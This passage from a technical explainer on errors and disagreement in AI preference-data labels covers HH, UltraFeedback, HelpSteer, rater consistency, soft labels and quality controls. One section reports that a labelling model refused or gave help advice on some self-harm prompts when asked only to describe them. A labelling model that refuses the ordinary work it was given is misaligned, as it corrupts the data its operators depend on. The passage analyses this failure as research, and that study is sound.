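With a sample of 50, a share of 42% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction. The sample also covers only mathematics, a subject in which the models of 2022 were weak. And an incorrect chosen response doesn't make the label wrong, as the published examples show:

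- For the square root of 9, the chosen response gives 3.16 and the rejected one gives 3. The label is wrong.
- For the equation 23z + 3 = 10, the chosen response gives 0.7 and the rejected one gives about 2.6. The solution is 7/23, or about 0.30, so both are wrong and the chosen response is closer.
- For 27 + 10, neither conversation ever reaches an answer. In both, the model says that it is a smart phone.

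Góral and colleagues suspect that raters tend to choose from the options they are given, even when every option is wrong. They tested this by giving 50 volunteers 30 addition questions with two options each. Three of the questions had no correct option, and participants could type any reply, including an objection. On average, they answered 26.5 of the 27 ordinary questions correctly but spotted only 2.02 of the three trick questions. The 2.02 average conflicts with the paper's more detailed counts, which say that 14 people spotted no trick question and 15 missed exactly one. Those counts would make the average at most 1.86. The experiment still makes it plausible that some people follow the instruction to choose instead of rejecting both options, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many. Anyone could also check these sums, whereas HH workers often faced questions whose answers they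 didn't know.

When annotators don't know the answer, they may judge a response by how it sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) compares overall preference scores with the specific errors in model outputs. The scores reflect many types of error but give too little weight to false statements and inconsistency. In a further experiment, the outputs varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive outputs, and assertiveness distorted their judgements of errors. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on such preferences makes models more assertive.

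Errors that raters share are harder to deal with than random ones. A second and third rater will usually correct a random mistake by majority vote. But if all three are inclined to believe a confident but wrong answer, they will agree on the wrong label, and the high agreement will make the pair look reliable.

### The UltraFeedback score bug

GPT-4 rated the answers in the UltraFeedback dataset separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. It also wrote a critique of each answer and gave it an overall score. The prompt in *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, set the scale for this score from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). In the published data, however, some answers with a damning critique had an overall score of 10.

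Argilla discovered the problem in November 2023 by reading the data. According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, staff sorted the records by the score of the chosen response and found many poor answers among the highest-scoring ones. They then compared the scores with GPT-4's critiques and saw that the two contradicted each other. An automatic check for missing or out-of-range values would have passed these records, because 10 is a valid score.

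dvsrepo (2023), in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, the issue that Argilla opened on GitHub, describes the bug as one that turns the lowest scores, 1 or less, into high ones, usually 10 but possibly 8 or 7.5. The issue doesn't identify the faulty code. It suggests dividing the affected scores by ten, which would be the right correction for a 1 that had become a 10.

The bug does the most damage when a developer converts scores into pairs. Suppose four answers to a prompt deserve scores of 8, 7, 6 and 1, but the bug turns the 1 into a 10. The worst answer now has the highest score, so it becomes the chosen response. The developer then picks the rejected response at random from the other three. All three are better than the chosen response, so the pair is mislabelled whichever one is picked.

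To count the affected records, Argilla's developers took the critique of each prompt's top-scoring answer and ran it through a small model that classifies text as positive or negative. About 1,800 of these answers had a score of 10 and a mostly negative critique. That is about 3% of the prompts, since almost 63,000 had a top answer that scored roughly 5 or higher. Scores between 8 and 10 were mostly acceptable even when the critique was very negative, which suggests that the bug mainly produced 10s.

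The correlation between score and critique sentiment shows the same pattern. It was 0.35 in the large group with a cut-off of 5, but −0.60 in the group of about 10,000 answers with a cut-off of 9, where higher scores tended to go with more negative critiques.

The count is approximate because the classifier also made mistakes. One critique said that the answer didn't follow the instruction and contained no output, then ended with polite advice, and the classifier rated it 99% positive. Argilla later put the number of problematic examples at about 2,000.

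For its own model, Notus, Argilla ranked the answers by the average of their four separate ratings instead of the damaged overall scores, and built new preference pairs from that ranking. The overall scores were still being repaired when Notus came out.

The new ranking changed the chosen response in about half of the pairs. Since the bug affected only about 3% of the prompts, nearly all of the changes must come from switching scores or from how ties are broken. Two ratings of the same answers by the same model therefore often disagree about which answer is best. *Helpful or Safe?*, a paper on the same dataset, points out that a single chosen-or-rejected label has to settle conflicts between the four qualities that GPT-4 rated separately. A developer who combines those ratings differently gets a different dataset.

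For the same reason, Notus's results are weak evidence of how much harm the bug did. Argilla trained Notus with the same recipe as an earlier model, Zephyr, which had used the overall scores. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 90.6% for Zephyr, and scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against 7.34 for Zephyr. These small differences reflect the new ranking as a whole, and removing the bug was a minor part of it.

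### When the labelling model refuses

Labels can also go wrong when rules, rather than a model, choose them. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) uses the language model Llama 3.3 70B to describe each prompt in a fixed format, with fields for the topic and for features such as whether the user wants step-by-step instructions. The model also describes each answer, for example as a refusal. Hand-written rules turn these descriptions into a verdict on each answer, and the answer with the highest-ranked verdict becomes the chosen response.

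In a test on 200 prompts, the model returned a usable description for 192. For the other eight, it wrote a refusal or encouraged the user to seek help, as if it were talking to the person who had written the prompt. All eight were among the 22 prompts about self-harm that were marked as harmful. The failure rate was therefore 4% overall but 36% in this group, where a wrong label could be especially dangerous.

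Lyu and Rahmani's software rejects any reply that doesn't match the format, and it keeps the rejected text for inspection. A less careful program might fill the gaps with default values. Their rules show what could happen if the defaults were a harmless topic and "false" for everything else about the prompt. Take a prompt that asks for a method of self-harm, with one answer that refuses and one that explains the method:

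| | Verdict with the correct description | Verdict with the default description |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that refuses | Justified refusal (rank 3) | Unjustified refusal (rank 1) |
| Answer that explains | Harmful compliance (rank 0) | Helpful compliance (rank 4) |
| Chosen response | The refusal | The explanation |

This reversal is hypothetical, since none of the 356 prompts behind the training data produced such a failure. But if a program rejects unusable replies by dropping every prompt that the labelling model declines to describe, the dataset loses many of its most sensitive prompts, and the average failure rate barely reflects the loss.

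A model's reply can be in the correct format and still be wrong. Six people described the same 200 prompts. In 139 of 182 cases, the model matched their most common answer on whether the prompt was a request for step-by-step instructions. In all 43 mismatches, the model classified the prompt as a request for instructions and the raters did not. Under the rules, this error can make an unjustified refusal count as justified.

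The result also depends on how the developer uses the model. Lyu and Rahmani asked the same Llama model to act as an LLM judge and give the verdicts directly. Of the 443 pairs that both methods labeled, they disagreed on 93, or 21%. These pairs had no human labels, so nobody knows which method was right more often. Repeating the question can also change the result. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4, asked several times to choose between two subtly different answers, picked each about half the time.

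### Published noise rates

Published estimates of the share of wrong labels range from below 2% to almost 50%. Many come from a compilation by Gao and colleagues of results for crowd workers, AI raters and reward models. A more recent set comes from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which applied Cleanlab's software to five datasets. The software flags a label when a statistical model trained on the data gives it a low probability. Nobody checked the flagged examples by hand.

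The table also includes the agreement check by Anthropic's researchers and two results from this section that are easy to mistake for noise rates.

| Labels | Share | What counts as wrong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, sample of HH | about 37% | Anthropic's researchers prefer the other answer | Bai and colleagues |
| Crowd workers, MT-Bench | 19–37% | Disagreement with a reference judgement | Gao and colleagues |
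| AI raters, MT-Bench | 15–34% | Same | Gao and colleagues |
| AI raters, Chatbot Arena (public votes on chatbot answers) | 22–36% | Same | Gao and colleagues |
| AI raters, HH | roughly 30% | Same | Gao and colleagues |
| AI raters, Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% | Same | Gao and colleagues |
| Reward models, four datasets | 21–37% | Same | Gao and colleagues |
| HelpSteer (human) | 3.6% | Cleanlab's software flags the label | Pan and colleagues |
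| UltraFeedback (machine) | 6.1% | Same | Pan and colleagues |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (human and machine) | 1.4% | Same | Pan and colleagues |
| HH (human) | 39.0% | Same | Pan and colleagues |
| Stanford Human Preferences (human) | 47.8% | Same | Pan and colleagues |
| HH, 50 mathematics questions | over 40% | The chosen response contains a wrong answer | Góral and colleagues |
| Rule-based machine labels, 443 pairs | 21% | An LLM judge prefers the other answer | Lyu and Rahmani |

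Averaging these numbers would be meaningless, first because the reference standards differ. Gao and colleagues define noise as disagreement with a ground truth, such as expert preferences, but they don't give the standard behind each figure. Researchers usually test a reward model by counting how often it disagrees with human choices held out from training. In that test, the human labels serve as the ground truth, although the second row of the table treats labels of the same kind as noisy.

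Disagreement can also exaggerate the error in a set of labels when the standard is itself unreliable. If the labels are wrong with probability $a$ and the standard with probability $b$, and the errors are independent, the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$d = a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

If each side mislabels 15% of the pairs, they disagree on 25.5% of them. If the workers and researchers were equally unreliable, the formula gives each an error rate of about 24% for the 37% disagreement in the first row. When both sides tend to make the same mistakes, for instance because both trust confident answers, they disagree less often, and the disagreement rate can understate the error.

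Pan and colleagues count something different, because their method judges single answers as good or bad instead of comparing two. Their HH data has 321,600 entries, about twice the number of pairs, so each pair probably became two entries, with the chosen response labelled good and the rejected one labelled bad. Chehbouni and colleagues found in their audit that many chosen responses in the harmlessness part are bad. The software could correctly flag the label "good" as implausible for these responses, which would raise the 39% even if no pair were mislabelled.

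A low share of flagged labels doesn't prove that the labels are right either. The software flags labels that break the pattern in the rest of the data, so it can miss mistakes that a rater makes consistently. GPT-4 may have rated UltraFeedback very consistently, which would help explain the 6.1%, but Argilla changed half of the chosen responses by using a different set of GPT-4's ratings.

The table's figures for HH (about 37%, roughly 30%, 39% and over 40%) measure different things, so their closeness doesn't show that independent studies agree on a noise rate of a little under 40%. The first comes from a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, and the second is the rate at which AI raters disagree with a reference judgement. The third depends on a statistical model applied to what are probably single answers. The last counts wrong answers to mathematics questions, including some that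 workers had correctly preferred to worse ones.

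## When is disagreement between annotators an error?

Suppose five people compare two answers to the same question, and three prefer answer A while two prefer answer B. The two may have misread something or clicked the wrong button. They may want a different kind of answer, such as a shorter one. Or some of the five may have had no preference until they had to fill in the form, and made one up on the spot. The votes look the same in all three cases. Yeh and colleagues sorted such splits in HH by re-reading the answers.

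The right way to treat a disagreement depends on its cause. A mistake can be corrected, but there is no true preference to recover from a made-up answer. When annotators really do differ in taste or values, each vote is right for the person who cast it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) therefore uses the word "variation" rather than "disagreement", which implies that the views can't all be right.

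### Asking the same person again

Adding raters gives a better estimate of how people split, but doesn't show why they disagree. Asking the same raters again a few days later is more informative. A rater with a settled preference should give the same answer, and one who misclicked will probably correct it. One who made up the answer may repeat it or change it.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar pairs of model answers were. They agreed only weakly with each other about similarity of meaning, but each annotator's ratings were stable when the same pair reappeared much later in reverse order. We would expect this pattern if people really differ in how they judge similarity.

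Preferences between answers can be less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two different situations could produce that rate. If people have a weak preference on every pair and follow it 80% of the time, their two choices match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, the result is also 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. Asking annotators how strong each preference is helps. Choices marked "slightly better" were less consistent, and the researchers tested their models only on pairs marked "much better".

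Another method is to ask annotators whether they stand by their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged how one sentence relates to another and explained each label. In a second round, they read everyone's explanations and approved or rejected them. A label counted as an error only if the annotators who gave it rejected all their own explanations for it, so a label that only one annotator chose was kept if that annotator still approved a reason for it.

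Written reasons are not always good evidence of a preference, though. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared AI responses and then explained their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One had picked an answer about why people associate Lucifer with Venus, then praised an answer that calls Lucifer a planet as "specific and accurate". Forgetting may explain part of this, since the page showed only one response, and some explanations matched the original choice. A person can forget a choice and still make the same one again, so the 91% figure doesn't measure how many preferences were made up.

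### Why raters split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets for which they had every rater's vote. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and the version of HelpSteer2 they used has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. That was the case for 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and assigned causes, often more than one per pair:

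| Apparent cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
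| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements between annotators come from individual tastes, not errors. For example, one pair of answers about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift has one answer of 356 words and another of 53, and it would be odd to call a preference for either a mistake.

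The table supports this only in part. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a reader can find a sensible cause even for a split caused by a careless click. The raters voted only once, and nobody asked them for their reasons. Three of the researchers classified the same 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately on the causes. The study shows that most splits *could* be reasonable, so "dissenting vote" is a poor definition of an error.

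LLM judges tend not to reflect disagreement between annotators. In MultiPref, an LLM judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where annotators preferred different answers, about as often as in pairs where they agreed (73.1%). When annotators were divided between an answer that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the one that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

### Raters who contradict themselves

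Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost random replies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looks for non-attitudes in ratings of language models. It distinguishes them from genuine preferences, from constructed preferences, which people form from whatever seems important at that moment, and from artifacts, such as answers from people who misunderstood the scale.

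They propose four tests of a rater's consistency: the same item at two times, the same request in different words, the same two answers in reverse order, and different items that concern the same value. For the first test, if $X_{\text{rep}}$ is the set of items that rater $a$ judged twice, with ratings $r_a(x,1)$ and $r_a(x,2)$, the score is

$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{rep}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{rep}}} \mathbb{1}\left[\,r_a(x,1) = r_a(x,2)\,\right]$$

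Guessing between two answers gives a score of about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, ratings within about 15 points of each other count as equal. A rater who consistently misreads "helpful" as "comforting" would still pass, because the test detects only inconsistent ratings.

Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases where the same person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and then 54 from one rater, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Since the researchers selected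 only contradictory ratings, the 25 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM.

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains harm ratings from the same 100 people on 150 prompts, from 0 (benign) to 100 (most harmful). Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. On three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

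Some of the other differences may be reasonable. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find an app's weaknesses "without exploiting them", but its supposed equivalent lacks that phrase. For another pair, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated safe purpose as a good reason to rate a prompt less harmful.

### The 18.6% result

The paper's best-known finding is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, Ghafouri and colleagues divided the variance of each rater's ratings on a theme, such as violence, by the average variance in random sets of that rater's ratings. They took a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The filter didn't use any of the repeated or reworded items.

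This measure can penalise careful raters. Suppose someone gives five increasingly dangerous prompts about weapons scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which have a variance of 800. If random sets of the person's ratings have the same average variance, the ratio is 1, even if the person would repeat every score exactly. This is likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues generated prompts to cover the whole range from benign to harmful.

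To measure the effect, Ghafouri and colleagues split the raters at the median ratio, then repeatedly drew five people and took their majority vote on whether a prompt was harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The filter removed half of the raters, not just a few bad ones. Seventeen of the 150 prompts is 11.3%, but the published figure is 18.6%, which fits either the sum of both counts (28 of 150) or 17 out of about 91, if the simulation used only some of the prompts.

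The filter also removed many of the lenient judgements, since the more consistent half, which it kept, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average. The demographic mix of raters probably changed much less, because race, gender, age, education, income and politics barely predicted a rater's ratio. But that evidence comes from a regression on 97 people, and small groups could still have lost much of their share. Li and colleagues interpret variation in the same ratings as a sign of different values, and found that educated, male and liberal raters tended to give lower harm scores. It is therefore unsettled whether the filter removes noise or a legitimate lenient view, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would improve a reward model.

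### A trade-off inside a single label

A single label can hide a conflict between values even when there is only one rater, such as GPT-4 in UltraFeedback. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 random pairs from that dataset with reward models to find out which values its labels favor. Two general-purpose reward models ranked the answers in the same order as the labels in 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs, but one trained on separate safety data did so in only 45.2%.

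The 74.6% and the 45.2% come from two outputs of the same model, ArmoRM, so the gap reflects what each output measures more than the model's quality. The paper's interpretation is that the labels contain a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. That is plausible, but 45.2% is only slightly below the 50% expected by chance, and the margin of error with 500 pairs is about four points, so the labels are nearly unrelated to the safety score rather than opposed to it. Many random pairs probably raise no safety question, and in those the safety score may respond to something irrelevant. A sample of pairs in which helpfulness and safety clearly conflict would be a stronger test.

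### Removing low-agreement pairs

The argument for removing examples with close votes is that their labels are unreliable. In a 3–2 split, the label flips if one annotator in the majority changes sides, and the retests suggest that annotators do change sides, especially when their preference is slight. NVIDIA left samples with high disagreement out of the original HelpSteer2 release. The best argument against removal is that users will still ask divisive questions, and a reward model trained without such pairs will have to score the answers based on what it learned from easier ones.

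Removing pairs with split votes also works against minorities. Suppose 20% of people hold a particular view, and five randomly chosen people vote on a pair where that view determines their choice. The probability of a split vote is 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵, or 67%. Under ordinary majority voting, the minority view would win about 6% of the time. If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, it wins in about 0.1% of those that remain. This is a serious problem for safety labels because, as Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, such labels lack a clear ground truth and depend on the annotators' backgrounds.

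A dissenting vote may be a guess rather than a minority view, in which case keeping it represents nobody's opinion. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model meant to separate guesses from real differences of opinion by estimating each annotator's competence and checking whether groups of annotators differ consistently. The model can discount spam while keeping a group's shared judgement, but it requires knowing who belongs to which group. Asking annotators the same question more than once doesn't require that information, and it also helps preserve the votes of someone who disagrees with everyone else but answers consistently. Since low agreement can come from either guessing or real differences of opinion, it is a weak reason by itself to delete a pair.

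### Storing a 3–2 vote as 0.6

Developers can also keep the split in the label. A preference record normally stores a 3–2 vote for A as "A chosen, B rejected", exactly like a 5–0 vote. A soft label stores the share of votes, here $q = 0.6$. If $\Delta$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-q)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

With $q = 1$, this is the usual preference loss. The two labels reward different score gaps:

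| Score gap $\Delta$ | Predicted share preferring A | Loss, certain label | Loss, soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.41 | 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 1.62 |

With the certain label, a larger gap between the scores always lowers the loss. The soft label's loss is lowest at a gap of 0.41, where the model predicts the actual vote split, and beyond that training pulls the scores back together. Storing the five votes as separate records, three for A and two for B, gives the same average loss as the soft label. A rater who calls the answers equal can count as half a vote for each.

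Five votes give a poor estimate of the share of annotators who prefer a response. If three of the five prefer it, a common 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 23% to 88%. And if the other two misclicked, the correct label is 1, not 0.6. Soft labels can also come from machine scores. *iREPO* (2024) derives them from UltraFeedback's scores instead of using win-or-lose labels, so they reflect GPT-4's ratings rather than disagreement among people.

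A single score gap also doesn't show whether five people are nearly indifferent or strongly divided. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every individual vote, the models became less confident about both the pairs that divided annotators and the pairs they agreed on. They then trained a model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer's score. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred answer about as accurately as a standard model trained on majority labels (66.4% against 66.3%). Given one divisive pair and one agreed pair, it identified the divisive one 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the standard model.

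## How is quality checked while people write and rate?

A project can catch many wrong labels and off-topic answers while people are still working on the data. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets and recorded which quality controls each reported. About 300 of the datasets had human annotators. The last column of the table gives the share of those publications that mentioned each control.

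| Control | What it catches | What it misses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written guidelines | Workers applying different standards | Carelessness, cases nobody foresaw | 60% |
| Qualification test | People without the skill or language | Loss of effort after the test | 18% |
| Hidden items with known answers | Random clicking | Errors on harder items | 9% |
| Several raters, with agreement measured | One person's slip | Mistakes that raters share | 52% |
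| Review by experts or other workers | False or off-topic answers | Records nobody reviews, errors reviewers overlook | 41% |
| Feedback to workers | Repeated misunderstandings | Work already delivered | 8% |
| Removal of workers | People who are often wrong | Occasional errors by good workers | 13% |

Nothing in the table protects the data from software that merges records or corrupts scores after people have finished.

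Klie and colleagues rated quality management as excellent in about 25% of the publications, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%. One of them made all the ratings, based only on what each publication reported. The sample comes from leading conferences and favors popular datasets, so typical practice may be worse. It also dates from November 2022, before most of the instruction and preference datasets described here were released.

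### Guidelines

Guidelines set what workers should reward and therefore which labels count as wrong. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reprints its project's guidelines in full. They define spam as unrelated text that contributes nothing to the previous prompt, which covers many off-topic responses. Volunteers who ranked replies had to put accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length. They also had to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. The ranking page let them mark every reply as factually incorrect, an option that HH's crowd workers lacked.

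For the code portion of HelpSteer3, NVIDIA asked raters to consider whether a program had enough comments and followed established style. Under this standard, a rater can reasonably prefer a well-commented program to an equally correct one without comments.

Even detailed guidelines don't cover every case. While building HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, had to decide whether an answer's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation, and how to score helpfulness when the request is unclear.

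### Selecting workers

The cheapest way to select crowd workers is to require a high approval rate on earlier tasks, which 26% of the publications reported doing. Klie and colleagues cite research that found no clear relation between such filters and the quality of the work. They recommend a paid test on the task itself.

Annotators for the first HelpSteer dataset took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses, according to *HelpSteer* (2023). HelpSteer3 required specialist annotators to have a relevant degree for science and mathematics, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. These requirements help with questions that an untrained rater can't judge, such as the mathematics in HH, but they don't show how carefully someone works once admitted.

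### Hidden items with known answers

A project can check workers' effort as they work by mixing in items that experts have already labeled. If a worker must get at least eight of ten hidden preference pairs right, someone who guesses passes 5.5% of the time, and a worker who is right 90% of the time fails about 7% of the time. With 20 items and a pass mark of 16, the guesser's pass rate falls to about 0.6% and the accurate worker's failure rate to about 4%.

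Hidden test items need an undisputed answer, so they tend to be easier than ordinary items. A worker who can spot nonsense but not a subtle factual error may pass every one. The method also works better for checking labels than written answers, because a request for a poem or a summary has no single correct response.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

With several raters per item, a project can measure how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because people who choose at random between two answers still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

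$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters compare the same 100 pairs:

| | Rater 2 prefers A | Rater 2 prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 prefers A | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Rater 1 prefers B | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 75 of the 100 pairs, so $p_o = 0.75$. If they kept the same totals but chose without regard to the answers, they would both prefer A in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of pairs and both prefer B in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore $p_e = 0.50$, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50.

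Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose two reviewers check 100 messages for spam. Both flag the same two messages, the first reviewer flags three more, and the second flags two different ones. They agree on 95 messages, but because both reviewers accept nearly every message, they would be expected to agree on 91.4% by chance, and kappa is only 0.42.

On a common scale, agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate", but Klie and colleagues point out that such boundaries are arbitrary. More than half of the publications that reported agreement gave the number without interpreting it.

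### How HelpSteer handles repeated ratings

The first HelpSteer dataset had one annotator per response. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA used at least three and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Wang and colleagues report an average of 3.41 annotators per sample, which implies that about one sample in five needed the extra two. NVIDIA kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the roughly 10% of samples in which those three still differed by more than two points.

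Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe a similar procedure for comparisons. Three to five raters choose a value from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They can't choose zero, but they can declare that neither response is valid. The software averages the three closest values and rounds the result:

| Ratings | Three closest | Result |
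|---|---|---|
| −3, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2: the second response is better |
| −1, −1, 1 | −1, −1, 1 | 0: released, but not used for training |
| −3, −1, 2, 3 | −1, 2, 3 | Dropped, because the values span four points |

In the first row, the result does not reflect the judgement of the rater who strongly preferred the first response. The rule corrects the label if that rater misread the question, but it discards the only correct judgement if that rater alone noticed a false statement in the second response.

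NVIDIA measured agreement between raters on these data with a weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after the software kept the three closest ratings for each pair and dropped pairs on which the ratings were widely split. Excluding pairs with a result of zero, which were 22% of those left, raised it to 0.878.

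Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability, but the filter would raise kappa even if the ratings were random. If five people chose between A and B by tossing a coin, at least three would always match, so keeping the three closest votes would give perfect agreement. The raw 0.489 is therefore better evidence of how well independent raters agree.

Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3, also after filtering. They credit this to strict recruitment, quality control and the filter together, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

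Kappa for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after several changes, including clearer guidelines, the removal of untrusted annotators and the rule about the three closest ratings. Dropping the samples with large differences between ratings raised it to 0.791. Kappa for coherence reached only 0.428. Part of the reason may be the same as in the spam example, since most responses scored close to the maximum for coherence.

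Raters can also agree because they share a bias. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favored whichever response they read last. If all raters see the responses in the same order, a bias towards the second one increases agreement. Randomizing the order for each rater would make this bias show up as disagreement.

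### Estimating each worker's accuracy

A majority vote gives a careless worker the same weight as a careful one. The Dawid-Skene model, published in 1979, estimates how reliable each worker is from the votes alone. Each worker has a table, called a confusion matrix, of the probability of each answer for each possible correct label. One worker may choose A 95% of the time when A is better, but choose B only 60% of the time when B is better, which would suggest a bias towards A. A spammer's answers have the same probabilities whichever response is better.

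Neither the correct labels nor the workers' accuracies are known at the start, so the software estimates each from the other. It can begin by using the majority vote on each item as a provisional label and comparing each worker's labels with these to fill in the confusion matrices. It then uses the matrices to recalculate how likely each label is to be correct, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

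This works because accurate workers agree with others more often. Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be better, that each worker is equally accurate on both, and that workers make mistakes independently. Two workers with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$ then agree with probability

$$a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j)$$

Suppose Ana agrees with Ben on 66% of pairs and with Carl on 66%, while Ben and Carl agree on 58%. If all three do better than chance, Ana must be right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl 70% each.

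Now Ben and Carl prefer A on a new pair, and Ana prefers B. The majority label is A. The model instead compares the odds:

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{(0.7/0.3)^2} \approx 1.65$$

The odds favor B, which has a probability of about 62%.

The model assumes that each item has one correct label, which isn't always true of preferences. When workers make the same mistake, it also counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy.

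Estimating each person's accuracy also requires many ratings from that person. HelpSteer3 keeps three ratings per comparison, or about 19 per person on average. Even with a perfect answer key, someone who got 15 of 19 right could have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 57% to 91%.

Klie and colleagues found only two publications that used the Dawid-Skene model. Among datasets with labels to combine, 34% used a majority vote, and 46% had no clear description of the method used. More complex methods can produce better labels, but majority voting is often hard to beat.

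### Reviewing written answers

Two people can write different but equally good answers to the same request, so someone has to judge each answer. OpenAssistant had over 13,500 volunteers, who wrote most of its 161,443 messages and added 461,292 quality ratings. They labeled messages for spam, guideline violations and quality. The system automatically removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam, while moderators reviewed those labeled as hate speech, sexual content or personal information.

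The project changed its settings over time. Kilcher and colleagues list a version that requires three reviews per reply and an acceptance threshold of 0.6. If the threshold applies to the share of favorable reviews, a reply passes with two out of three. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of bad replies, about 10% of bad replies will then still pass. The share is higher when reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

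Kilcher and colleagues tested the moderation with software that detects toxic language. Deleted messages scored 1.965% for obscenity on average, compared with 0.574% for those that stayed. This is evidence that moderation removed some offensive text, but it is little evidence of how well moderation handled off-topic or false answers. The project also released the messages it had filtered out as spam, so other researchers can check those decisions.

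Paid projects can afford more review. Scale AI had people check every HelpSteer2 annotation at least twice, in addition to automated checks. When reviewing everything costs too much, experts can inspect a random sample to estimate the error rate. Only 18% of the publications in the survey by Klie and colleagues reported such an estimate, and the median estimate was 6%. The median sample had 200 items, which at a 6% error rate gives a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500 items.

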